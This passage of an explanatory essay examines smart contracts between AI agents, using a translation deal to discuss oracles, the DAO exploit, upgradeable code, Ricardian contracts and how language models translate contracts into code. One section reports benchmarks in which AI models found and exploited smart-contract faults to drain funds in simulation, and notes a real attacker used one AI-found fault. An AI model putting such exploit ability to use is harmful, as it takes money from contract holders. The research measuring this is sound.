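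1. **Deployment.** S or B sends the network a transaction that contains the program. Every node stores it at the same address, where both agents can inspect it before they commit.
2. **Deposit.** B transfers $1,000 to that address, in a digital token that tracks the dollar. From then on, the money moves only as the program allows.
3. **Call.** Someone sends a message that asks the program to run one of its functions. The sender signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature without knowing the key. The sender also pays a fee, called gas, for the computation.
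4. **Computation.** Every node runs the function on the same input. The rules leave nothing to chance, so all the nodes should get the same result, and they outvote any node whose hardware fails.
5. **Settlement.** The nodes add the transaction to the next block of the ledger, and the balances of S, B and the program change in every copy.

Nodes follow the rules because they earn money by doing so. In Bitcoin, Grimmelmann explains, the participants who produce new blocks earn currency for them only if the others accept those blocks. Anyone who ignores the rules ends up extending a ledger that nobody else uses.

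The program for one week of the deal could be as short as this:

```
deposit():   B pays in $1,000
             pages = 0

log(n):      if the caller is the page logger
             and it is not yet Friday midnight
             and n is from 1 to 100 and not logged before:
                 pages = pages + 1

settle():    if Friday midnight has passed
             and nobody has settled this week yet:
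                 pay S $10 × pages
                 return the rest to B
```

Someone has to call *settle*, because the program doesn't start by itself at midnight. If S and B are both owed money, each has a reason to call it.

In week 3, B deposits $1,000 and the page logger records 80 pages by Friday midnight. The program then pays S $800 and returns $200 to B.

This removes the original temptation to keep the money and translate nothing. If S delivers no pages, it now gets no money, in week 4 as in week 1, and B can't take its deposit back once S has done the work. The deal therefore no longer unravels from the last week, even if S and B know nothing about each other and neither could afford a lawsuit.

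But the $800 includes $50 for the five pages with wrong terminology, because the program counts pages and doesn't check them. S also loses the whole $200 for Saturday's 20 pages, whereas under the lawyer's version of the contract it would have owed $40 for delivering them late. If S's agent has read the code, it will withhold those pages until B offers to pay for them separately, so B may have to bargain for the last fifth of its manual.

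S and B could avoid this by coding a gentler rule for late pages before they sign.

### Who tells the program that a page arrived?

The program can't read B's folder, so it relies on the page logger. If S did the logging, it could log 100 blank pages on Monday evening, and if B did, it could log none and collect its $1,000 on Saturday. They need a third party, or software that neither controls, to act as an oracle, a source that reports facts from outside the ledger.

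Grimmelmann describes three kinds of oracle. The simplest is a person whom both sides trust, much like an arbitrator. Another is a data feed, such as software that copies share prices from a financial website. The third, a consensus oracle, asks a group of people and uses the answer they agree on, sometimes rewarding them for agreeing.

An oracle may be wrong or corrupt, but Grimmelmann points out that it also has to interpret the contract. His example is a well-known American dispute over a sale of frozen chicken. The buyer thought "chicken" meant young birds suitable for frying, while the seller thought any chicken would do. The judge considered dictionaries, the negotiations, trade usage, government standards and market prices, then decided that the buyer hadn't proved its case. If payment had depended on an oracle, its report on whether the seller had performed would have settled whether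 old hens counted as chicken.

S and B could use an oracle that records only the time of each upload. This requires almost no judgement, but it lets S earn $1,000 with 100 blank pages. To prevent that, they could tell the oracle to log only pages of publishable quality. The oracle then has to decide whether the five faulty pages qualify, and has the same difficulty as a judge reading the one-line note. The program moves the money as soon as someone calls *settle*, so if S and B want a right of appeal, they have to code that too.

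A consensus oracle wouldn't necessarily do better. It assumes that people will find it easier to converge on the truth than on a lie. That seems reasonable if the question is whether 80 files arrived. But if the question is whether a wrong product name makes a page unpublishable, each member earns the reward by guessing what the others will answer. People aren't very good at this, and in the insurance experiments by Solan and colleagues, even judges overestimated how many others shared their reading.

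### The DAO

In 2016, a group of investors used a smart contract on Ethereum to run a venture-capital fund called The DAO. Members put in Ether, Ethereum's currency, and would vote on which projects to fund. On 17 June, an unidentified user exploited a mistake in the code and moved about $60 million in Ether to a contract that only this user controlled. Grimmelmann puts the total at stake at more than $150 million.

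The investors had never intended the program to permit the withdrawal, but it did, and nobody had forged a signature or broken into a computer. Their written terms also gave them little basis for complaint, because the terms referred to the code at a particular address on "the Ethereum blockchain" and ruled out any obligations beyond that code.

After a month of argument, a large majority of Ethereum's users upgraded their software in July to accept a special block that gave the investors their money back. A minority refused because they thought this betrayed the purpose of a blockchain, and the ledger split in two. The majority's version kept the name Ethereum. The withdrawal still stands on the minority's version, Ethereum Classic.

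### Is code law?

Supporters of smart contracts sometimes say that "code is law". In its strongest form, this means the parties have agreed to whatever the program does, so there is nothing left to interpret. On this view, the user who withdrew $60 million was entitled to it. Most of Ethereum's users disagreed and had the power to reverse the withdrawal.

Grimmelmann argues that the slogan was wrong even before anyone reversed anything, because a program can't determine its own meaning. The expression 3/2 gives 1 in version 2.7 of the programming language Python and 1.5 in version 3.7. Nothing in the expression shows which version applies, so its meaning depends on which rules people have agreed to call Python. The meaning of a program on a blockchain likewise depends on the rules that the blockchain's nodes run, and a community can change those rules. After Bitcoin's users disagreed in 2017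 about how much data a block could hold, an eight-megabyte block became valid on the new Bitcoin Cash ledger but remained invalid on Bitcoin's.

The DAO's terms show how this can create ambiguity. "The Ethereum blockchain" referred to one ledger when the investors wrote it, but after the split it could refer to either of two, much as "Peerless" could refer to either ship. If S and B's program had been running that July, each ledger would have had a copy of it.

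"Ambiguity" seems a less accurate word for the quarrel that led to the split. By then people knew what the code had done and were arguing about whether to let the result stand. The majority made one exception and didn't redefine any of the program's instructions, much as a parliament might cancel a debt without disputing what the loan agreement meant. Grimmelmann would reply that a parliament can change a contract's effects while its words keep their meaning, whereas a program on a blockchain has no meaning apart from its effects. That reply depends on a broad sense of "meaning", but one needn't accept it to agree with his practical conclusion that the code determines who gets the money only as long as enough people keep running it as before.

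Grimmelmann accepts that code is usually far more definite than prose once people have settled on a way of running it, and that translating a term into code can force the parties to be clearer about what they want. Words like "publishable" cause frequent small disagreements, while the disagreements over code that he calls "occasional earthquakes" are rarer but larger.

The DAO's investors had enough money at stake to persuade most of a network to intervene, but nobody will split a ledger over S's $200. S and B can therefore treat the program's result as final. This protects each of them from the other's later reinterpretations, but it also means that neither can expect the network to reverse the result if the code contains a mistake.

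The result is also only as secure as the network. In January 2019, attackers briefly controlled most of the computing power behind Ethereum Classic, whose community had refused to undo The DAO's losses. They used that power to replace part of the ledger and spend about $500,000 worth of its currency twice.

### When both sides would rather be flexible

B might not mind that 20 pages arrived on Saturday. Under an ordinary contract, it could excuse this and pay S the full $1,000. Sklaroff argues in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* that businesses rely on this kind of tolerance and that smart contracts take it away.

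In Sklaroff's main example, a vendor has sent a customer poor goods and wants to make up for it by giving her 60 extra days to pay. With a written contract, the two can agree on this over the phone, but with a smart contract they need to draft a new one, unless they foresaw the extension and included it in the original code as an option. Drafting also raises new questions, such as what happens if the next shipment is poor too.

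Vague standards don't work well either. Sklaroff points out that the nodes must all get the same output from the same input, so they can't execute a term like "commercially reasonable efforts". Even blockchain companies use such terms. Ripple, which runs a payment network, gave the software consortium R3 an option to buy five billion units of its currency, XRP, at $0.0085 each, in return for help with its business. The price rose to about $0.20, making the option worth roughly $1 billion. Ripple then sued, alleging among other things that R3 had failed to negotiate a longer-term deal in good faith. R3 replied that Ripple had no right to cancel. A program could have let R3 buy the currency at once, but Sklaroff doubts Ripple would have agreed to one without first defining every way R3 might fail to meet its obligations.

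The history of electronic data interchange gives some support to Sklaroff's argument. Firms began using it in the 1970s to exchange orders and invoices between their computers, and enthusiasts expected it to replace paper contracts. It succeeded in a more modest role, partly because managers still sorted out glitches and disagreements among themselves. Sklaroff adds in a 2018 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that courts gradually give vague terms stable meanings, which benefits everyone who uses those terms later. Private programs do not add to these shared meanings.

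However, the parties can easily avoid some of the problems that rigidity causes. For example, B can send S another $200 from its own account. This works whenever the side that gained from the code is willing to give the money back and the other side can wait for it. It wouldn't help the vendor's customer if the program had already taken money she needed during those 60 days.

S and B could also add one general clause to the program:

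```
amend(x):    if both S and B have signed
             and nobody has settled this week yet:
                 pay S $x and return the rest to B
```

If they also put off settlement until Sunday, they can divide week 3's money however they like, even if they didn't foresee late pages. Sklaroff objects that a renegotiation feature only moves costs to the drafting stage, but this one takes very little work to draft. Its main weakness is that both sides have to sign. If B prefers to keep the $200 and the pages, S can't make it use the clause. Under an ordinary contract, S could at least threaten to sue for the value of its work.

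### Code that someone can change later

Developers can make a whole contract replaceable by splitting it into two programs. Users send their money and calls to a proxy, a program with a permanent address. The proxy passes each call to a second program that contains the rules. To fix a mistake, someone points the proxy at a new version of the second program, and users keep using the same address.

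Upgradeable proxies are uncommon. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found that they made up 3% of 44 million contracts. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) traced 32,186 proxies on Ethereum and found that only 583 (1.81%) had ever been upgraded. These figures count every contract equally, regardless of how much money it holds, so they may understate how much money depends on code that someone can change.

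An upgrade can help only if somebody has the power to make it, and that person could misuse that power. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) mentions several ways to control upgrades, including giving control to a single account, requiring several people to sign, and holding a vote. If B's account alone controls the proxy, B can wait until S has delivered and then install a version that returns the whole deposit to B, so S is back to relying on B's word. If both have to sign, B can't do this, but either side can block the repair of a mistake that favours it. A platform could hold the power instead, but S and B would then have to trust it.

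A waiting period between announcing an upgrade and applying it gives users time to leave. This helps someone who can withdraw a deposit, but it's less useful to S, who can't withdraw a week's work. *UPC Sentinel* (2025) notes that frequent upgrades without clear explanation can also make users lose confidence. So the easier a contract is to correct, the less it offers the certainty that led people to choose code.

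### AI agents that search for faults

The DAO lost its money because one person found a mistake that the investors had missed. AI agents can now search thousands of contracts for such mistakes.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a test on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. In simulation, ten models together broke into 207 of them and took $550.1 million. To check that the models weren't just remembering old attacks, the researchers separately examined results on 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Three models, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, broke into 19 of these, for up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that sum, so the number of break-ins is probably a better guide to ability than the amount taken. Anthropic has since reported that its later model Claude Mythos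 Preview did better on an updated version of the test than every other model it evaluated.

Xiao and colleagues also ran two of the models on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known faults. Both found two new faults, worth $3,694 altogether. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 a contract. Four days after the models found one of the faults, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

At that price, an attacker spent an average of $1,738 for each fault found. If every contract had held only $1,000, like S and B's, the search would have lost money. If the cost of searching has halved since then, the same search would make about $130 per fault. Holding a small sum no longer gives much protection, though S and B's program is far simpler than most of the contracts in the test and should contain fewer mistakes.

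*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 541 past attacks to test how well agents find, exploit and repair faults. The agent with the best overall results, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, identified the fault in 37.5% of cases. When asked to exploit a fault, it took on average about 44% of what the real attacker had taken, at a cost of $2.39 a case. Its repairs blocked the original attack in 47.9% of cases, but they blocked it and kept ordinary transactions working in only 23.4%.

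Most of the contracts could not be repaired at all, because only 153 of the 541 used a proxy. Huang, Jiang and colleagues had enough data to test repairs on 94 of those 153. For 116 of the 541, the public could see only the compiled machine code, not the source code, so the promise that anyone can read a smart contract does not always hold in practice.

Other tests used code from audits, in which specialists check a contract for mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reported in February that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 71.0% of its exploitation tasks, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released just over six months earlier. The audit firm OpenZeppelin (2026) then found that at least four of the supposedly serious faults in the test could not be exploited in practice. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) criticised the test's reliance on material from audit contests. The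 increase between the two models is therefore more informative than either score.

The most recent figures come from another audit firm, Dedaub, which gave agents the code from eight projects it had already audited (Mansouri, *AI Smart Contract Audit*, November 2026). Together, the agents found 32 of the 61 serious faults that the human auditors had reported. On the six projects written in Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, a typical agent found 45% of the reported faults, up from 23% in June. The agents also found 16 serious faults that the auditors had missed. Dedaub sells audits, so it has an interest in Mansouri's conclusion that AI can't yet replace them, but the figures show the agents improving quickly.

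### What literal code means for the parties

If S and B agree that the code is their whole contract, they also agree to everything it permits by accident. For example, if they leave out the words "and not logged before", the program will pay S $1,000 for a single page that S gets logged 100 times. A judge reading a legal text would almost certainly reject such a result.

Like an outsider, S's agent has every reason to look for a mistake like this before signing, and to keep quiet about one in its favour. If B uses a weaker model, it may accept a contract that S understands better. B could still go to court, as one side did in the Singapore case *Quoine v. B2C2* over trades made by software, but it would first have to find out who owns S.

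B can have its own agent check the code, which should cost very little for a program this short. But B has a harder task than an attacker. Mansouri compares a bug bounty, which rewards finding any serious fault in any project, with an audit, which aims to find all of them in one project. The attacker's task is like the bounty, and B's is like the audit. If nobody can upgrade the contract, B also has to find the faults before it pays the deposit.

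The agents in Dedaub's test caught 6 of the 8 faults that the auditors had rated critical, but only 15 of the 39 rated medium. According to Mansouri, the medium faults they missed tended to lie in business logic, accounting and the project's own specification. Such faults are hard to find from the code alone, because the code may run perfectly and still do something the parties didn't want. If S and B's program pays nothing for Saturday's pages, that could be a mistake or what they agreed. B's agent can't tell which unless S and B have also written down, in words, what the program is supposed to do.

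## Can one agreement be both legal text and program?

If S and B write down in words what their program is supposed to do, they have two records of one deal. The program can handle the payments, and a judge can read the words if something goes wrong. For this to work, the two records have to stay connected, and S and B need to know what happens if the records conflict.

### A contract that a payment can point to

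Ian Grigg and Gary Howland worked on connecting legal text and programs in the 1990s, when they developed Ricardo, a payment system for trading bonds online. Each payment had to identify the asset being transferred. Digital cash systems used numbers for this. As Grigg recounts in *The Ricardian Contract*, the first real currency on one early system was number 4, supposedly because test currencies had taken 0 to 3. A number gives little information about a bond, whose terms may cover what happens if another company takes over the issuer or if the issuer buys back its own shares. These terms are mostly legal text and don't fit into database fields.

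Their solution, the Ricardian contract, uses the legal document itself as the identifier:

1. The issuer writes the contract as a text file that people can read. Labelled entries, such as the currency's symbol and number of decimal places, let a program pick out the values it needs.
2. The issuer signs the file with a digital key and includes the public keys that others need to check the signature.
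3. Anyone can compute the file's hash, a short string that a standard formula derives from the text. Changing a single comma produces a different hash.
4. Every payment record includes the hash.

In the translation deal, each $1,000 payment would carry the hash of S and B's agreement. If B later deleted a sentence from its copy, the copy's hash would no longer match the one in the payments. Grigg calls this kind of gradual rewriting by the stronger party "frog-boiling". The hash also shows which of several drafts the parties were using. Grigg's system used the hash function SHA-1. Researchers have since produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a new system would need a stronger function.

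The hash fixes the words of the agreement but not their meaning, so "publishable quality" is as vague as before. In Grigg's design, only the issuer signs and everyone else accepts the terms as they are, whereas S and B would both have to sign.

### Linking the words to the code

Grigg later described a version that joins prose, parameters and code. *Smart Contract Templates* (Clack and Bakshi, 2016) develops it for banks. A standards body publishes a template for a common type of deal, and the parties negotiate the wording and fill in the parameters. Each parameter has a name, a type (such as a date or a number) and a value. Standard code reads the values and carries out the deal, so banks can test the code once instead of writing a new program for every trade.

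S and B might mark up their agreement like this:

| Words in the agreement | Parameter | Value the program receives |
|---|---|---|
| "100 pages a week" | PagesPerWeek | 100 |
| "$10 a page" | PagePrice | 10 |
| "by 23:59 in London each Friday" | Deadline | Friday 23:59 |
| "S has one day's grace" | None | None |
| "of publishable quality" | None | None |

A parameter can also be a formula. Clack and Bakshi describe a demonstration by Barclays in which a user highlights a clause about daily interest and turns it into an expression that multiplies the cash balance by the interest rate and divides the result by 360, or by 365 "in the case of pounds sterling". The clause doesn't mention a variable called *currency*, so someone has to work out that the exception needs one. At 5% interest on £1 million, leaving out the exception would overcharge the borrower by about £1.90 a day.

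### One day's grace

S and B have made a similar mistake by not marking the day's grace as a parameter. As before, the program pays S $800 for week 3 on Friday night and returns $200 to B. On Saturday, within the day's grace, S delivers the other 20 pages and asks for its $200, but B now has both the pages and the money.

This mistake is easy to correct before signing. S and B add a parameter for the grace period, and the program waits until midnight on Saturday before it settles. But they have to notice the omission first, and Clack and Bakshi themselves ask how anyone can be certain of having identified every parameter. S and B therefore need a clause for conflicts they have missed. It could take one of three forms:

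- **Prose governs.** If the text and the program differ, the text prevails.
- **Code governs.** If they differ, the program prevails.
- **Code performs and prose decides disputes.** The program's result stands unless a party objects within seven days. If one does, a judge applies the text.

If the prose governs, B probably owes S $200. But the program has already paid B, so S has to recover the money, which could easily cost more than $200. S also has to win the argument about what the text means. B might argue that a day's grace stops B from ending the deal over a late page but doesn't entitle S to the full price. If the program had refunded B for late pages in weeks 1 and 2 and S had not complained, a judge could treat that as evidence for B's reading.

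If code governs, B keeps the $200 and the sentence about grace has no effect. S could have predicted this by reading the program, but an owner who read only the text would have expected a day's grace. The clause also leaves the five faulty pages unsettled. The text requires publishable quality, but the program paid for the pages without checking them. B would claim $50, arguing that the text fills a gap in the program, while S would argue that the two conflict and the program prevails. S and B would have to specify whether a term missing from the program counts as a conflict.

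If the code carries out the agreement and the legal text governs disputes, S can object on Saturday and a judge will apply the sentence about grace. If S doesn't object, Friday's payment becomes final after a week. The arrangement works better if the program holds back the money the parties might dispute. For example, it could pay S $800 on Friday and keep the other $200 until the week for objections has passed. B would then lose the use of $200 for a week whenever pages were late, and either side could delay a payment by objecting without good reason. Requiring a deposit from whoever objects, to be forfeited if the objection fails, would discourage baseless objections.

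Clack and Bakshi's view is closest to this last arrangement, though they don't draft such a clause. They divide a contract into operational parts, which a program can carry out, and non-operational parts, which typically determine what happens after a dispute. They prefer courts and arbitrators to code that nobody can stop, partly because banks often change an agreement partway through, for example by giving a borrower a payment holiday.

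S and B can also avoid some conflicts by giving the program only terms it can apply exactly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) assigns value ceilings, expiry dates and access permissions to code, and leaves prose to cover whether a judgement was reasonable or whether an agent kept to the spirit of its instructions. People who ran an online exchange for information came to divide terms in much the same way, according to notes from the Foresight Institute.

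### What language models lose in translation

Someone still has to turn the chosen terms into code, and S and B's agents would probably do it themselves. Wijayakoon and colleagues tested how much of a contract is preserved in this step. They gave five legal contracts to four models, which newer ones have since surpassed, and obtained 20 programs.

They modelled each program and its contract as Petri nets to compare them. A Petri net is a diagram of conditions and events in which tokens mark the conditions that currently hold. An event can happen only if every condition leading to it has a token, and when it happens, it moves tokens to new conditions. In S and B's deal, for example, "B has paid" would need a token before "S delivers" could happen. Following every path through the diagram gives every sequence of events that the contract allows. Two lawyers helped check the models of the legal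 contracts.

Wijayakoon and colleagues then calculated each program's *fitness*, the share of the legal contract's sequences that the program reproduces in the right order:

| Contract | Obligations | Powers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipper and carrier | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pizza delivery | 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
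| Meat sale | 3 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Digital currency | 0 | 7 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy trading | 3 | 3 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only contract that every model reproduced in full was the only one without powers, such as a right to end the deal. The pizza contract has the same number of obligations and possible sequences but adds two powers, and no program reproduced it in full. Five contracts are too few to show that powers caused the difference. But the digital-currency terms let the issuer pause the whole service, and three of the four models left this power out. Every sequence in the terms ends with a pause, so those three programs scored zero even though some of their other functions worked.

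The models' programs also allowed sequences that were not in the contract. A second measure, *precision*, is the share of a program's sequences that belong to the contract. Claude's program for the digital currency allowed 28 sequences and had a precision of only 43%. Llama's scored zero because it let ordinary users carry out actions that the terms reserved for authorised accounts.

Goel, Gliozzo and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis*, ran a much larger test with newer models. They had a model describe existing smart contracts in about 140 words of plain English each, and had a model write a new program from each description. They then sent the same transactions to the old and new programs and counted how often the two behaved alike.

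On 500 contracts, programs written straight from the description matched the original in 53.9% of steps, and 2.6% of them passed every test. When the system first asked a simulated client a list of questions and later checked doubtful points with it, the programs matched in 72.9% of steps and 19.6% passed every test. In a smaller experiment with 92 contracts, programs written from a complete requirements document of about 1,700 words matched in 91.0% of steps, and 59% passed every test. Details missing from the short description therefore accounted for much more of the shortfall than the models' inability to write the code.

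These figures don't directly measure how well a model translates a legal contract. The descriptions came from code, and the simulated client could read the original program, so it gave better answers than a real client might. Some mismatches also had little to do with the deal. In the best system, 45% of the wrong steps called a function that was missing from the new program or took different inputs there, details the description often hadn't specified.

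The most useful questions were about who may do what, when an action must fail, what limits apply and whether anything is unusual. One description of a contract for managing funds listed its operations but not who could use them. The model wrote a program that let only the owner pause the contract, and it matched the original in 25% of steps. After the client explained that anyone could use every operation and that the contract did not track tokens, the match rose to 100%.

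The same habit could hurt S. If a model writes S and B's program so that only B may call *settle*, B can leave S's money in the program indefinitely. Nothing in the prose supports that restriction, but it would look like a sensible security measure.

A vague standard such as "publishable quality" creates a different difficulty, because the model has nothing exact to translate. It can leave the standard out of the program or replace it with B's acceptance of the page, which would again let B reject good pages.

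### Checking the translation

Another model may not reliably judge whether the program matches the text. When Goel and colleagues planted mistakes in working contracts, a model that judged the code caught 65% of them but also flagged 80% of the contracts with no planted mistake.

The same researchers had previously relied on such a judge in *SmartEval* (Goel, Capponi and colleagues, 2026), which covers 9,000 generated contracts and lists missing logic as the most common failure, at 35.3%. The judge scored the generated contracts 8.29 points higher on average than the human-written originals. But when the team later replayed transactions, programs from its original system matched the human-written contracts in only 39.3% of steps, a lower share than programs that a model wrote in a single attempt. Part of the reason was that a security check rewrote the code and removed behaviour the client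 had asked for.

People miss such errors too. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a small trial in which an early-2024 version of ChatGPT translated four legal statements into formal logic. The author, who judged the results, didn't notice three of the failures until preparing the paper.

Running the program on agreed examples is a better check. Before signing, S and B could write down what each should receive if 80 pages arrive on Friday and 20 on Saturday. If they agree on $1,000 for S and the program pays $800, they have found that the program leaves out the day's grace. This catches mistakes only in situations they think of, but they don't need to read code.

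Starting from a formal description may also help. In *On LLM-Assisted Generation of Smart Contracts from Business Processes* (2025), language models generated smart contracts from 165 formal process models instead of prose. The best language models achieved F1 scores of at least 0.8, where 1 means nothing was omitted or wrongly added, but the paper concludes that this is still too unreliable for programs that move money. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a more cautious procedure, in which a tool suggests clauses from a curated library, the parties or their lawyers approve them, and the software applies only the approved versions.

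### Signed permission to buy

Payment protocols for agents already combine readable terms with machine checks, though for a narrower purpose. Google's AP2 is meant to let a merchant and a payment provider confirm that an agent has its user's permission to buy something. Version 0.2 of the AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, defines two signed records, a checkout mandate that authorises a particular purchase and a payment mandate that authorises the payment for it.

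Each mandate can be open or closed. Suppose B's owner wants its agent to buy a week's translation while they are away. The owner signs open mandates that set limits, such as a maximum of $1,000 and an expiry time. S sends a signed offer, and B's agent signs closed mandates for that exact offer. Before accepting, S must check that the purchase falls within the owner's limits, and the payment provider must check the payment. Both checks must run in deterministic code, even if S otherwise uses a language model. The payment mandate contains a hash of the offer, so it can't be used for a different purchase, much as a Ricardian payment refers to one contract.

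Anyone who adds a new kind of limit to AP2 must also supply the algorithm that evaluates it. That works for a price ceiling, but no such algorithm exists for "publishable quality." The mandates can show what B's owner allowed and what B's agent bought, but not whether the pages were good enough to publish. The specification lets the parties use the mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute, but leaves the process for resolving the dispute to others.

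*Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025) proposes a protocol that covers more of the deal and lets agents license data and other intellectual property to each other. One agent makes a request, the other proposes licence terms in a standard format, and they may negotiate. The requester accepts by creating a blockchain token that records the terms, and the provider then delivers. The format has separate fields for enforcement by code, enforcement by legal institutions, governing law and dispute resolution, but the parties still have to fill them in sensibly.

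The proposal's sample code shows how easily words and program can diverge. According to a comment in the code, the original terms apply if the agents fail to agree on changes. But the program overwrites the original royalty as soon as the requester suggests another. If someone ran it as ordinary Python, a requester could suggest 0% instead of 5%, never accept the revised terms, and still get the licence at 0%. Muttoni and Zhao describe the code as highly simplified, and the error would be easy to fix, but the comment would mislead anyone who relied on it.

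### A logo with one milestone

In June 2026, ClawBank and Shodai announced a Ricardian contract between AI agents. ClawBank gives agents access to bank accounts and helps them form companies, and Shodai runs agreements as programs. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported from the companies' account that two incorporated ClawBank agents agreed to a single-milestone sale of a logo. They negotiated the scope, price, deadline and acceptance terms, signed the text through an ordinary e-signature service and linked it to a Shodai smart contract. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, said it was not a scripted demo and that the agents' only goal was to find another legal entity and buy or sell something.

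If the account is accurate, agents can take a small deal from negotiation to a signed text with a working program attached. But both agents came from ClawBank, which had an interest in the deal succeeding. The companies reported no late delivery, rejected logo or conflict between the text and the program, so the demonstration didn't test which of the two would prevail if they conflicted.

Shodai claims less in its technical documentation than the announcement might suggest. It does not claim that its agreements are legally final or enforce themselves without human involvement, and its system moves money only after an authorised party signs an instruction. If the buyer had refused to sign for the logo, someone would have had to read the acceptance terms and decide whether the seller had earned its fee.

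## Who enforces each kind of contract, and what must the enforcer know?

If S and B can't agree about the five faulty pages, someone or something outside the deal has to settle the dispute and enforce the decision. That could be a court, an arbitrator (a private judge the parties choose), a platform that holds B's deposit, or a ledger that runs a program. Each uses different information and has different powers.

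| Enforcer | What it works from | Facts it can use | What it can order | Can it undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | The agreement in any form, plus testimony about its meaning | Whatever the parties can prove | Damages, return of money, sometimes performance | Yes, on appeal or by ordering repayment |
| Arbitrator | The same | The same, but the parties can choose an expert in their trade | Much the same, but only a court can force a party to obey | Rarely |
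| Platform | Its own rules and the job description | Files and messages that it holds or receives | A division of the deposit, or suspension of an account | Yes, but its own terms may forbid it |
| Ledger | Program code | Data on the ledger, including an oracle's reports | Only the transfers in the code | Only if the code allows it or enough users intervene |

Suppose B had warned S about a slot at the printer's, and the 20 late pages made B miss it, which cost B $300. A court could award B the $300 even if the contract doesn't mention printers. A platform could pay B only out of the $1,000 it holds, and only if its rules cover that kind of loss. The smart contract S and B considered earlier would return $200 to B whether the delay cost B $300 or nothing.

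Courts usually order a party that breaks a contract to pay money rather than to perform it. The Zehmers were an exception and had to hand over their farm because the law treats each piece of land as unique. A judge is unlikely to order S's owner to translate 20 pages when B can buy the translation elsewhere and claim the extra cost.

If S's owner ignores an arbitrator's award, B has to ask a court to enforce it. The court will normally do so without rehearing the case, which saves time but means an arbitrator's wrong reading of "publishable" will probably stand.

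A court or arbitrator is of little use if B can't find S's owner. A platform or ledger that already controls the money can still act against an anonymous account.

### What both sides know and neither can prove

Suppose S's agent ran short of time in week 3 and skipped its terminology check on five pages. S's owner can see this in the logs. B's editor, who has worked on such manuals for years, notices the errors at once. Both sides know the pages are poor, but B may be unable to prove it.

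A judge who doesn't read German needs an expert. S can also hire an expert, who may testify that the trade accepts these terms. If B's editor has worked on the files before the hearing, S can claim that B introduced the errors. The best evidence of the skipped check is in S's logs, which S has no reason to volunteer.

S and B can solve part of this in advance. If they record a hash of each file when it arrives, B can show which text S delivered. The American statute on electronic transactions treats a message as received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, even if nobody looks at it. The statute doesn't settle how the sender proves when that happened, so it helps to record the time as well.

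The cost of proving a fault can be a bigger obstacle than the enforcer's lack of knowledge. If an expert charges $150 and B has an 80% chance of recovering $50, B would spend $150 to recover $40 on average. The fault is then unverifiable in practice, although any competent translator could confirm it. An arbitrator who translates manuals for a living could read the five pages in half an hour, without an outside expert. Whether a fact is verifiable therefore depends on the enforcer, so S and B should choose one who can judge their vaguest clause.

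They could also check a random sample. Suppose S saves $2 a page by skipping the terminology check, and skipping it always produces an error. If an expert reads one page in 50 and S pays $100 for each bad page the expert finds, skipping the check costs S an average of

$100 / 50 = $2 a page,

which just cancels the saving. B then pays for two expert readings a week instead of 100. However, American courts refuse to enforce a charge far out of proportion to the likely loss, and a wrong product name on a $10 page may not do $100 of harm. A ledger would collect the $100 regardless, once an oracle had reported the expert's finding.

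### Whose deal is it?

Before a court can order anyone to pay, it has to connect the agents' deal to their owners. In the United States the main rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. The Massachusetts version, the General Court's *Section 14*, accepts contracts between electronic agents "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The intention that contract law requires comes from programming and using the machine, so S's owner can't escape the deal on the grounds that no person knew about it at the time.

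According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, New York is the only state that has not adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. A federal statute on electronic signatures and the Uniform Commercial Code make up the rest of the legal framework.

Section 14 leaves the contract's terms and the effect of any mistake to ordinary contract law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that the Act also lets individuals avoid a transaction if the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. A contract can't take this right away. A company that owns B would not count as an individual.

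The main international template is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations trade-law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024. It has no force in a country until the legislature enacts it. The official edition, which includes a guide for legislators, covers both deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and systems whose output can vary (UNCITRAL, 2025).

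Under article 7, an agent's action belongs to whomever the parties' agreed procedure identifies. If they agreed on no procedure, it belongs to the person who used the system to take the action. The guide lists factors for identifying this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If a translation company runs S on one firm's model and another firm's platform, the deal normally belongs to the translation company. The company can't disown the deal merely because the outcome was unexpected.

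Attribution does not decide who bears the loss when an agent does something strange. Article 8, which countries may leave out, covers one such case. The other party can't rely on an action if the agent's owner could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the owner didn't expect it. If B's agent agrees to pay $2,500 a page, S's owner should realise something has gone wrong. But if it agrees to pay $16, $2 more than a page is worth to B, S has no reason to notice the mistake, and B has to pay.

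The United States seemed in no hurry to add to its rules in early 2026. The Uniform Law Commission, which wrote the Uniform Act, announced seven committees in *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026). Their subjects included deed fraud and pet ownership after divorce, but not electronic agents.

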